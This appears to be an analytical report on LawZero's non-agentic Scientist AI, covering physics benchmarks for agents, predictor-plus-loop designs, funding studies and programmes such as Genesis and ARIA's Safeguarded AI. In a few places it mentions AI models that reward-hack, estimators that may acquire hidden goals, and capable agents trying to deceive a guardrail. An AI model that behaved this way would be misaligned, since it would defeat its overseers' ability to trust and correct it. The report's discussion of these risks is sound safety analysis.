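Suppose LawZero's system matches agents at equal compute on a broad set of scientific problems. If the chance of this is 40% when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the result quadruples the odds of the claim to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%. It would take 15 independent results of the weaker kind to raise the odds as much, and a series of protein models from one laboratory would not be independent.

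The stronger test also carries a risk for LawZero. It would have a 60% chance of failing if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, so a failure would lower the funder's estimate from 10% to about 7%. An organization that wants only good publicity might prefer the protein model.

The funder should also ask how many attempts LawZero made. If it tried ten separate fields, with the same 40% and 10% chances in each, at least one success would be very likely if the claim were true and about 65% likely if it were false. Learning only that at least one attempt succeeded would raise the estimate to about 14.5%, less than half the figure for a single test announced in advance. All these percentages are illustrative, and a funder would have to use judgement to choose its own. The calculation is most useful for showing which disagreements matter, because two funders can agree on the result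 but disagree about how likely it would be if the claim were false.

### What general models and agents can already do

A new scientific result from a non-agentic AI also has to compete with results from the systems LawZero hopes to make unnecessary. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) presented 57 physics problems, from undergraduate exercises to research. The best models of the time did not solve most of the research-level problems.

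By October 2026 the position was very different. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in areas such as quantum field theory, fluid flow and cosmology. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. The agents received no hints. They could write and run code in both versions of the test but search the web in only one. The researchers ran each agent once and marked only its final answers.

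| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) | Total cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Codex | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 with Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

The best agent solved almost every problem, at about $2.33 each. The researchers first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts, they found that those errors were in the experts' own solutions.

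The results also show why equal compute is hard to define. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. DeepSeek's model processed about 27 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra but cost less than a third as much, so neither token count nor cost would be a reliable measure of compute by itself.

Most agents did almost as well when they could not search the web. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. Without web search, the agents still planned their work, ran programs and reacted to the output, so this version does not test AI without agency. A better comparison would give a non-agentic system new problems, since Chandra's group has published these, and let a person run any code it suggested.

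The one problem that no agent solved is weak evidence of a gap that LawZero could fill. It required finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and Scientist AI should be good at inferring laws from observations. But it is only one problem, and its solution depends partly on a play on words in the question.

The test is also limited to problems that experts had already chosen and that involve applying known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues report that agents have produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and that in their experience agents are poor at choosing interesting problems or changing direction when one proves too hard. In mathematics, by contrast, agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

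Marking only final answers can also hide faulty reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems that require models to derive published results and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. Models still leave out arguments and make mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as errors in algebra. A system that gave a sound explanation with each answer might have an advantage on such tests.

General models are also catching up with specialized ones. Researchers once trained separate models for calculations in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests models on 75 problems in that field and finds that general-purpose models can now solve challenging ones without such training. This fits what AI researchers call the bitter lesson: general methods that benefit from more compute tend to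 eventually beat methods designed for one domain. IFP replies that specialized models can save lives in the meantime, and that general models will need the same scientific datasets.

LawZero would therefore gain little from matching experts on well-defined calculations, where agents are already nearly perfect and cheap. Predicting the results of expensive experiments looks more promising, because an agent can't check its answer by running a few lines of code. Even there, agents could quickly start using a specialized model as a tool, which would confirm that the model is useful but also strengthen the systems it was supposed to compete with.

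### Does a predictor in a search loop become an agent?

A strong result might also depend on more agency than its developers admit, because combining a predictor with a loop can produce an agent. For example, a program might use a predictor to rate 10,000 molecules, keep the best hundred, alter them and run the predictor again. A critic could argue that a system needs such loops to compete in science, and that adding them would turn a non-agentic system into an agent.

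In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues answer this objection by separating the part of the system that acts from the predictor, which must remain honest and only estimates probabilities. Agency can belong to people or to the scaffold, the ordinary code that determines when to query the predictor and how to use its answers. Engineers can read and audit this code, so its goals are explicit.

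They add that the system may use a tool only to make its answer to the current question more accurate. It must treat the tool's output as evidence, never as a reward, and any new document must first go through contextualization. If developers train a component to choose tools, they should judge it by the accuracy of the resulting predictions, not by its effects on the world. In the 2025 design, the predictor also keeps no memory between questions.

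These conditions exclude some popular ways of automating research. IFP describes laboratories in which a model trained by reinforcement learning selects which data to collect, directs the machines and then updates itself. LawZero's predictor could not learn this way, because under consequence invariance it cannot be rewarded for suggesting experiments that turned out well.

The reply is convincing about hidden goals, since a predictor can remain honest inside a program with an openly stated aim. But an honest predictor does not make the whole program safe. A program told to find the most effective drug might still choose a harmful way to find it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents.

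Whether a loop is a sign of agency depends mainly on whether it selects actions to reach a goal and how much it can do without a person's approval. GenCast feeds each 12-hour forecast back into itself to produce the next, but this isn't a sign of agency because it never selects an action.

A laboratory that presents a result as non-agentic should report who chose the experiments, what the program was set to maximize and how many steps it took between human checks. It should also test the predictor without the agentic loop. If most of the performance remains, prediction accounts for most of the result. If performance drops sharply, the result is better evidence for agents with an honest component than for a non-agentic system.

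## Do scientific results bring in donors, investors and researchers?

Scientists who win recognition tend to attract more money and colleagues afterwards. Two large studies, one of grants and one of prizes, measured this increase by comparing winners with similar cases that did not win. Neither study examined a safety organization, and both measured what follows a reward rather than a discovery. They still give a rough idea of what LawZero could expect if specialists celebrated one of its models.

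### What follows a first grant

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed young researchers in the Netherlands who had applied for a €250,000 grant. The Dutch science funder scores the applications and pays for those above a cutoff. Researchers just above the cutoff are probably no better than those just below it, so the grant probably caused any later gap between them.

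Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They had a 26% chance of winning a particular mid-career grant, compared with 10% for narrow losers. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which success brings more success even between people of equal merit.

Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff, so the winners did not seem to earn the extra money through better science. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality. The losers were also less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. 40% of them applied, compared with 59% of the winners. But this explains only part of the difference in later funding. If 59% of the winners had still applied but had succeeded at the same rate as the losers who applied, about 15% of the winners would have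 won the later grant, not 26%.

A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, similarly found that winners later raised more research income but did not produce more or better-cited work overall, although the women among them gained citations. The Dutch effect is probably larger than usual, because in some other countries applicants who narrowly won later did only slightly better than those who narrowly lost.

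The finding suggests that LawZero's grants can attract further grants without a scientific result in between, which fits its history. But Bol's comparison holds only for people near a cutoff, and Bengio was already among the most honoured researchers in his field. LawZero also negotiates directly with ministers and foundations, who do not rank hundreds of applications by score. The lesson about persistence probably applies better, since an organization that stops asking for money will raise less.

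### What follows a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied whole research topics. They collected 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace over the ten years before the award in papers, citations, newcomers and three other indicators.

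The prizewinning topics began to outgrow the matched topics within a year. After ten years they had 40% more papers and 33% more citations. They attracted 37% more newcomers, almost half of whom were publishing for the first time, and 47% more star scientists (the most cited 5% of a discipline). They also kept 55% more of the scientists who already worked on them.

These are averages, and only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches. Jin and colleagues also present the link as an association, not as proof that prizes cause growth. A prize committee may see signs that a topic is about to grow quickly, even if its past growth doesn't show them.

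More money does not seem to explain the growth. For 2,853 of the topics, Jin and colleagues could check grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. These topics had received no more money than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed flat afterwards. Other funders may have behaved differently, but in this sample prizes drew people to a topic without increasing its funding. That is discouraging for an organization that hopes to raise funds through scientific prestige.

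If LawZero won a prize for a protein model, the prize might also draw biologists to protein modelling without interesting them in non-agentic AI. Growth was strongest after prizes that were specific to one discipline and rewarded recent work, so a biology prize for a new model would be well suited to increasing research in biology. Something similar has already happened with GFlowNets, one of the methods behind Scientist AI. A page from ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and science, credits them with speeding up the discovery of drug molecules.

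More hopefully, the study by Jin's team hints that attention spreads to a winner's other work. The researchers linked each prize to about four topics on average, because they included everything the winner was known for. Their averages therefore include topics that the prize committee may not have had in mind. This is only a hint, because they did not separate those topics from the ones that earned the prize.

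### How much money is available?

AI for science attracts much more private investment than AI safety does. *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug discovery market*, from the market-data company New Market Pitch, counts more than US$3.1 billion for drug-discovery start-ups from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The same company's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* puts investment in AI safety companies at about US$626 million for 2025. Drug discovery alone therefore received about four times as much per quarter. This ratio is approximate because both totals depend on which firms the company chose to include.

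Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to commercialize AlphaFold, raised US$2.1 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). The investors included its parent company, Alphabet, and state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Britain. Isomorphic had not yet disclosed any drug candidate for clinical trials, according to BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026*. AlphaFold's success probably helped the firm attract these investors, but the money is for designing drugs.

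AI safety depends more on philanthropy. Its largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for LawZero's launch. Coefficient says it committed US$351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who want to work in the area). Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, reports this figure and notes that Coefficient's public database is incomplete. The database omits, for example, a US$160 million grant announced in July 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors, directed more than US$60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

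| Source of money | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in AI drug discovery | Over US$3.1 billion | January 2025 to March 2026 | 38 publicly disclosed rounds |
| Investors in Isomorphic Labs | US$2.1 billion | May 2026 | One round |
| Investors in AI safety companies | About US$626 million | 2025 | 25 deals |
| Coefficient Giving | US$351 million | 2025 | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
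| Longview Philanthropy | Over US$60 million | 2025 | Money it directed for itself and other donors |

These figures cover different periods and mix investments with gifts, so they can't be summed into a reliable total for either field. Safety philanthropy is also growing quickly. Longview's running total rose from US$89 million at the end of 2025 to US$266 million in June 2026, and the bulletin says another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, plans to give US$100 million this year.

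LawZero has better access to the smaller pool of funding, because investors in drug discovery expect shares, which LawZero cannot sell. After a scientific success, LawZero could set up a company or license the model to one, but that company's investors would want it to develop drugs, and LawZero would have to negotiate a share of the proceeds for its safety work.

Safety donors, by contrast, already fund research without asking for a discovery in biology or physics. FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, announced more than US$30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. LawZero had about as much at its launch, and two funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, have backed both organizations. FAR.AI plans to spend the money on subjects such as deception by AI systems and formal safety cases. Donors like these would probably value a good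 test of a guardrail more than a good protein model.

### What a health funder buys

Foundations that care about science or health are another possible source of money, because they have large sums and do not need shares in return. The Gates Foundation gave US$8.47 billion in 2025 (*Our funding*), about 40 times the maximum that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. But the foundation generally accepts no unsolicited proposals and does not fund work on health problems in high-income countries. A LawZero model that helped treat a disease of wealthy, ageing populations might therefore not qualify, even if the science was good.

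The Gates Foundation and Anthropic committed US$200 million over four years to AI projects, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*. The largest share is for health in low- and middle-income countries. Scientists will use Anthropic's model, Claude, to screen possible drugs and vaccines, starting with polio, the virus HPV, and the pregnancy disorders eclampsia and pre-eclampsia. Claude is also supposed to make malaria and tuberculosis forecasts easier for health workers to use. The rest of the money is for education and for helping people, including small farmers, earn a better living.

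The US$200 million isn't directly comparable with LawZero's much smaller grant, which was probably around US$5 million, because it includes the value of Anthropic's engineering time and free access to Claude. Anthropic is therefore a donor as well as a partner. The foundation contributes grants, programme design and experience in the field. It gave LawZero money for safety benchmarks and algorithms, whereas the agreement with Anthropic funds the use of an existing model.

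The comparison shows that LawZero faces strong competition. Anthropic could offer a general model that already works, with engineers to adapt it, and the foundation did not insist on a non-agentic design. OpenAI had agreed to a US$50 million partnership with the foundation in January. To win a comparable role, LawZero would have to show that Scientist AI chooses better vaccine candidates than Claude, or that its probabilities are reliable enough to save laboratories much wasted testing.

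The agreement could make such a comparison easier, because Anthropic and the foundation plan to publish datasets and benchmarks for health tasks, which LawZero could use to test its own system. A good result on a test the foundation helped design, for a disease it already works on, would be more likely to win a grant than a good result in a field LawZero chose for convenience.

### Investors also pay for promises

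Investors sometimes fund a company before it has results. In March 2026 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, raised US$1.03 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The Paris company was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs promised technology that would handle the real world better than products such as ChatGPT.

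Investors agreed to put about US$1 billion into AMI, which they valued at US$3.5 billion before the investment, so they would own about 23% of it afterwards. LawZero started with about US$30 million, roughly a thirty-fourth as much. Both founders had won the same prize and had an unusual plan for AI, and neither had a finished system. AMI raised its money nine months later and has different aims, which may also explain part of the gap. But the most obvious difference is that LeCun could offer investors a share of future profits, and a scientific result would not remove that difference.

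Lila Sciences, an American company that uses AI to propose experiments and builds laboratories to test them, also raised large sums early. It came out of secrecy in March 2025 after raising US$200 million in its first round. Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) reports that by September it had raised another US$235 million at a valuation of about US$1.23 billion.

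At a conference in June 2026, Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, and NVIDIA's vice-president for healthcare, Kimberly Powell, argued that the scientific method and agentic AI have the same structure: pose a question, gather context, observe, reason and act (Fortune, 2026). Bengio's proposal leaves the acting to people. Investors who agree with von Maltzahn and Powell might admire a LawZero result but ask why the system cannot run its own experiments.

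NVIDIA has backed very different approaches, so its donation of compute to LawZero is no sign that it prefers non-agentic AI. It also invested in AMI, and the US National Science Foundation says NVIDIA is paying US$77 million towards open scientific models in a project with the agency.

A strong result can help attract investors. Robert Stanislaro of the consultancy FTI told BioSpace that investors back young biotechnology companies when the science is unusually strong, when the other investors are good, or when a significant event is credibly close. But any one of these may be enough, and AMI's funding round suggests that a famous founder, which LawZero already has, may also be enough.

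### When would a scientific project pay for itself?

Suppose LawZero spends US$8 million on a model for one scientific field, and the model has a 25% chance of producing a result good enough to bring in US$60 million that LawZero would not otherwise have received. On average, the project would bring in US$15 million (25% of US$60 million), nearly twice its cost.

The project may still lose money for the safety programme, because the new funders may restrict their grants to science. The share of the new money that must be free for the wider programme is:

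share needed = cost ÷ (chance of success × extra money)

The break-even share here is 8 ÷ 15, or about 53%. If funders let LawZero use 60% of the money as it likes, the wider programme gains US$1 million on average, but if they allow only 30%, the programme loses US$3.5 million on average, even though the organization as a whole grows.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Average extra money | Share that must be free |
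|---|---|---|
| Original example | US$15 million | 53% |
| US$20 million of the US$60 million would have come anyway | US$10 million | 80% |
| The chance of success is 15% | US$9 million | 89% |
| The chance of success is 10% | US$6 million | More than 100%, so the project cannot pay for itself |
| US$3 million of the cost pays for work LawZero needed to do anyway | US$15 million | 33% |

The second row is easy to overlook. LawZero might announce a protein model, receive a large grant a month later and credit the model, even though the funder had decided to give before the announcement. Bengio's reputation makes this mistake more likely, since he can raise money without a result.

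The last row is the best financial argument for a scientific project. If LawZero has to build training software and test the estimator anyway, a scientific field might be a convenient place to do it. The only additional cost would then be making the model good enough to impress specialists. That cost could be substantial, because a model can usefully test the method long before it beats the best tools in its field.

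An average also doesn't show the risk that LawZero would spend US$8 million and receive nothing extra, which would happen in three cases out of four. That loss would have been more than a quarter of the money LawZero had at launch, but it is less than 4% of the full Canadian and German commitment. LawZero can therefore afford the risk more easily now, when it needs the extra money less.

If a health foundation paid the whole US$8 million for the project, even a modest amount of unrestricted money afterwards would be a financial gain for LawZero. But LawZero's researchers would still be working on the foundation's problem instead of LawZero's own, and for a small organization that may matter more than the money.

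### Whom LawZero needs to hire

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026, and Ramadori told The Logic that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 in the years to come. Hemmadi reported that in February, when LawZero was preparing a fundraising campaign, Solomon had set a target of more than 200. Many of its researchers have come through Mila, according to Riehl, but one institute is unlikely to supply several hundred more. The new Berlin office should help LawZero recruit in Europe.

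LawZero's job advertisements show which skills it is looking for. The requirements for its *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* include research experience in technical AI safety and the ability to run machine-learning experiments, but not training in a natural science such as biology or chemistry. Its *ML Research Scientist (probabilistic inference)* would develop amortized inference, in which a neural network learns to approximate long probability calculations so that the system doesn't have to repeat them for every question. LawZero also advertised for a *Machine Learning Manager* to lead researchers and technical hiring.

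The job advertisement closest to a scientific project is LawZero's *ML Developer (Applied Research) Montreal*. The developer would start applying Scientist AI to real-world problems and build models that could form the basis of LawZero's products. Those problems could come from a scientific field, but the work could also be building guardrails for banks or software companies.

All these people have other options. Anthropic pays researchers in its four-month safety fellowship US$3,850 a week and gives them about US$15,000 a month in compute, according to *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a post on Granted AI's company blog. The stipend is equivalent to about US$200,000 a year, for people early in their careers. LawZero does not state a salary in its advertisement for a safety researcher, but it promises at least 20 days of holiday, a retirement contribution of at least 4% and the chance to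 shape the Scientist AI research programme.

Compute attracts researchers too, because without it they cannot test their ideas at a realistic scale. NVIDIA's donation and the September commitment greatly improved LawZero's position, but academics and other non-profits also have new sources of compute. NVIDIA co-founder Jensen Huang and his wife Lori are funding US$108 million of computing for universities and non-profits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research*. A project by Canada and Britain offers dedicated compute and grants of up to C$1.8 million to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Bengio is on the project's advisory board (Government of Canada, 2025). A researcher who likes LawZero's ideas could therefore work on them elsewhere.

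### Who would come because of a scientific result?

Domain scientists are the most likely to respond. A biologist who sees a better protein model has a reason to use it, improve it or join the team that made it. Jin's study is consistent with this, since the newcomers it counted had begun to publish on the prizewinning topic itself. There are also many possible recruits. Researchers published about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Stanford HAI. But a paper on a new LawZero model would have to stand out among tens of thousands of others.

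Machine-learning researchers might be more interested in how LawZero got the result. If its method beat standard training with the same data and compute, they could hope to use it in other fields. They would have little reason to move to Montreal if LawZero merely had better data. A controlled comparison would therefore be both the best evidence for the design and the best way to attract the engineers LawZero needs most.

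A protein model would not answer alignment researchers' main questions, which are whether training can produce an estimator with hidden goals and whether a guardrail would detect a capable agent that was trying to deceive it. LawZero seems to understand this. It says in an advertisement for a director of evaluations that the director will publish test results "to build trust with the wider AI safety community". Some alignment researchers have doubted that Scientist AI can be built, and a working model in any field might persuade them to take it more seriously. But a smaller experiment on deception would probably persuade more of them.

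Recent hiring does not suggest that safety organizations need scientific results to grow. LawZero launched with more than 15 researchers and had about 40 staff a year later. FAR.AI, relying on its safety research, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year. Neither example shows why people took the jobs, and a famous result might have attracted more or better applicants.

The people who join LawZero will also affect what it does next. If half of its next 60 hires were biologists, they would make up 30% of a staff of 100. Many would reasonably want to continue with biology and would have the skills to win grants for it. LawZero could limit this effect by hiring a few domain scientists as advisers and leaving most of the modelling to people who also work on the guardrail.

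Timing matters for the same reason. A ten-person scientific project would have taken 25% of LawZero's staff in July 2026, while it was still building the main parts of Scientist AI. The same project would take 10% of a staff of 100 and about 3% of a staff of 300.

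## Would governments fund non-agentic AI through their science programmes?

LawZero won its largest commitment by persuading ministers in Canada and Germany that they needed safe AI of their own. Governments also fund AI through science programmes, where officials compare applicants by what they would add to fields such as medicine, energy or materials research. A narrow scientific result should matter more to these officials than it did to the ministers. How much it would help a non-agentic group depends on whether the officials mainly want data and predictions or want AI agents to carry out the research.

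### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to bring together its 17 national laboratories and some of the country's most powerful supercomputers, according to the newsletter article *White House Orders AI for Science*. The department hopes to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics.

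The order, in the Federal Register (2025), describes a platform with two main purposes. Researchers will use federal data to train scientific foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks in a field, and will create AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. A non-agentic group could contribute to the foundation models, but the platform will probably combine them with agents. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) calls the platform "closed-loop". In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, and the AI uses the result to propose the next one.

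Scientist AI's designers would keep a person in that cycle, which would slow the work. Suppose a robotic laboratory needs two hours for each experiment. Running day and night, it completes 84 a week. If a scientist must approve each experiment and works five eight-hour days, it completes at most 25. The scientist could keep the machines busy by approving a batch every evening, but the system could not use the first result in a batch to choose the second experiment. This would hardly matter in a simple survey of many materials, but when each result changes what is worth testing next, it would slow research enough for a funder who wants to double productivity to notice.

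The Institute for Law & AI points out that the order, as an executive order, cannot provide new funding, so the mission depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners. IFP notes that the White House's research priorities for the 2027 budget also include AI that speeds up discovery.

The energy department also plans prize competitions. These could suit a non-agentic group, because judges usually reward performance regardless of how a system is designed. But Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA are among the mission's partners, and they will help train models on federal data that outsiders may not have. LawZero is also Canadian, which could count against it in what the order calls a national effort.

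On safety, the Institute for Law & AI sees an opportunity to modernize the oversight of dual-use research, which can be used for harm as well as good. Such oversight would not necessarily favour a predictor over an agent, because a model that designs proteins could help someone make a toxin even if the model has no goals.

### The case for specialized models

IFP wants science funders to pay for more models like AlphaFold. It calls them natural law models, which learn how some part of nature works from experiments or physical simulations. Most of its examples are predictors without goals, but IFP recommends them because it expects them to speed up discovery, not because they are non-agentic. It expects both people and AI agents to use them.

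IFP argues that the data would keep their value even if the bitter lesson holds and general models overtake specialized ones. Developers could add a new dataset to a general model's training, use it to adapt an existing model, or give it to a model to analyse. Scientists would still have to set training objectives and check the outputs. Model designs invented for one science might also be useful elsewhere.

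This is a better argument for funding data than for funding any particular model. If general models catch up in three years, the dataset will still be useful, but the specialized model may not be. A funder who accepts IFP's reasoning might therefore spend most of the money on data that agents will also use.

IFP recommends that funders create datasets, provide compute, attract new methods and train scientists to build models. It suggests attracting new methods through prizes and focused research organizations, which are non-profits that each build a single tool or dataset that neither companies nor universities have a reason to make. One such organization now develops Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. LawZero is also a non-profit, but it aims to build a general system, so it might have to set up a separate organization for one scientific field to qualify. That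 organization would need its own staff and would have no particular duty to work on guardrails.

Another of IFP's recommendations fits Scientist AI better. It wants funders to support research into how scientific models work internally, because a model may have learned something about nature that scientists don't yet know. In one case, researchers examined a model that recognized types of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and found visual features they had missed. If Scientist AI's explanations proved reliable, they could make such findings easier to extract.

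IFP is also more cautious about automated laboratories than the Genesis order. It thinks they are ideal for varying conditions step by step to find the best result, but that exploratory work still needs people, since many great discoveries came from following up something unexpected. That leaves room for a system that advises human scientists. IFP discusses misuse, such as the design of harmful viruses, and suggests testing models and restricting access to them. It does not discuss AI systems that develop goals of their own.

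The UK's AI for Science Strategy has a similar framing and policies, according to IFP. For example, a British government project called OpenBind is producing large, standardized datasets on how small molecules bind to proteins, which developers can use to train models for drug discovery. This kind of spending neither favours nor penalizes non-agentic designs.

### Doubts about agents among the G7's research funders

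Public funders have also heard warnings about agents. In November 2025, research funders and institutes from the G7 countries, Spain and the European Union met in Ottawa as a group called Research 7+. NSERC, the Canadian funder that hosted the meeting, summarized their discussions with invited experts in its *2025 Research 7+ Meeting Report*. The report does not represent the members' official positions.

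The experts observed that AI was becoming more agentic in science, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and running automated laboratories. They warned that current generative models were not reliable enough for this role. The models lack calibrated uncertainty, give inconsistent results and may "reward-hack", or score well in training without doing what their developers intended.

These criticisms are close to Bengio's reasons for building Scientist AI, but the experts did not propose giving up agents. They suggested checking mathematical claims with proof software, requiring code and data that others can rerun, and asking for explicit estimates of uncertainty. An agent could meet all of these requirements, and a well-calibrated predictor would start with an advantage only on the last. The experts also suggested AI agents that fetch data on demand as one way to protect privacy.

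One participant compared large general models to elephants and small specialized ones to bees, and suggested that the public would benefit most from a few elephants and many bees. A LawZero model for a single field could attract funders who like this idea. But LawZero wants Scientist AI to become a large general model, so these funders might pay for its early scientific work and then lose interest in its main project.

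The experts also warned funders not to mistake benchmark scores for real value. In environmental modelling, simple statistical methods had sometimes worked better in practice than newer neural networks. A record score from LawZero would therefore impress these experts less than a tool that a hospital or weather service had adopted.

The leaders of the funding bodies did discuss safety, and concluded that public funders should consider investing in it, as well as in interpretability (research into how models work internally) and evaluation. They also agreed on three joint initiatives: exchanges of researchers and computing time, common standards for sharing data, and principles for the responsible use of AI in research. NSERC describes these plans as aspirational and not binding, and gives no budget for them.

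The principles may eventually matter most to a non-agentic group. They are supposed to clarify when researchers should not use AI, and what "safety case" they need when AI plays a material part in producing a scientific claim. If funders required a safety case for grants, researchers might find it easier to write one for a predictor than for an agent that had taken thousands of actions. That would be an advantage for non-agentic AI, but funders have not yet adopted such a requirement.

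### ARIA's attempt to prove that safety pays

The UK has already tried something close to winning support for safer AI through practical success. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Under the original plan, from early 2024, researchers would first show that advanced AI could bring large economic benefits under mathematical safety guarantees. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that this success would then help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers".

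A gatekeeper resembles LawZero's guardrail, but ARIA wanted a mathematical proof where LawZero relies on a trained estimator.

A post on the Ink & Switch website by Dei Vilkinsons, chief executive of the start-up HASH, illustrates the method with a delayed vaccine shipment that is slowly getting too warm. The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of the situation, including the shipment's temperature, the weather, the possible routes and the replacement stock. The second is a safety specification, which might forbid delivering any batch that has failed its quality assessment. An AI controller then looks for the cheapest and fastest solution, such as a new route or a pause in cold storage. Finally, a verifier proves that the controller will obey the specification with at least a stated probability.

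The proof covers every situation the world model represents, including combinations that have never happened, such as a port closure during a surge in demand. Tests on past shipments could not cover all of these. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and an event the model leaves out could still cause harm.

#### What the demonstration teams had to do

In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for demonstration teams, ARIA set out to disprove the view that AI with safety guarantees would be worth no more to the economy than ordinary AI. In effect, it hoped to show that the safety tax could be negative, because operators might use guaranteed AI for tasks they would never give to an ordinary system.

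ARIA preferred fields without major unsolved scientific problems, where operators needed high trust and already had a method that could serve as a baseline. Full deployment also had to be worth billions of pounds. Its examples included power grids, railway signals, clinical trials and vaccine supply chains. The programme therefore tested whether practical usefulness can win support for safer AI, and only indirectly whether a scientific discovery would.

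The first phase offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, or roughly £540,000 each, for work until March 2026. The teams had to find out what operators needed, gather data or simulators, write test problems of increasing difficulty and plan a route to deployment, but they were not expected to deliver finished systems. ARIA then intended to give two to four teams about £8 million more to build a proof of concept and a deployable product. It hoped that an operator would be using such a product by 2028.

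#### What they delivered

ARIA chose nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team worked on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to help balance the power grid. Multi-agent reinforcement learning could let each device make its own decisions, but grid operators had not adopted it because it lacked safety guarantees.

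PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's web page, lists two main outputs, both from 2026. The first is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. The second is a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilize the grid by rapidly adjusting how much power their chips use. Both are useful engineering research, but neither is a gatekeeper operating on a real grid.

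HASH studied the supply chains of drug companies. During 2025 it held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and created realistic synthetic data. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes six possible uses, including rerouting shipments before they get too warm, with pilots to follow in 2026. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), a June interview, Vilkinsons still described real-world applications as a goal for the coming year. He said company data were often messy and much of the important knowledge existed only in employees' heads.

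HASH also concluded that the method works best for systems that recommend or take specific actions, because a verifier can check the consequences, and is less suitable for systems that only predict or monitor. This is discouraging for a group that builds pure predictors, although HASH expects most companies to start with prediction tools before they trust an AI to recommend decisions.

#### Why ARIA changed the programme

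Both teams delivered much of what the first phase required. The real demonstrations were to come in the second phase, which ARIA cancelled.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit that would develop the AI for the gatekeeper. The call for applications (ARIA, 2025) closed on October 1, 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that November in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that he had stopped the selection because leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon appear in those models anyway.

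ARIA later dropped the second phase of demonstrations as well. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong. Ammann adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

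| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Support the gatekeeper | Larger, with AI agents as the main users |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Demonstrations, first phase | £5.4 million for about ten teams | Existing projects continued to their planned end |
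| Demonstrations, second phase | About £8 million for two to four teams | Replaced by cybersecurity projects |

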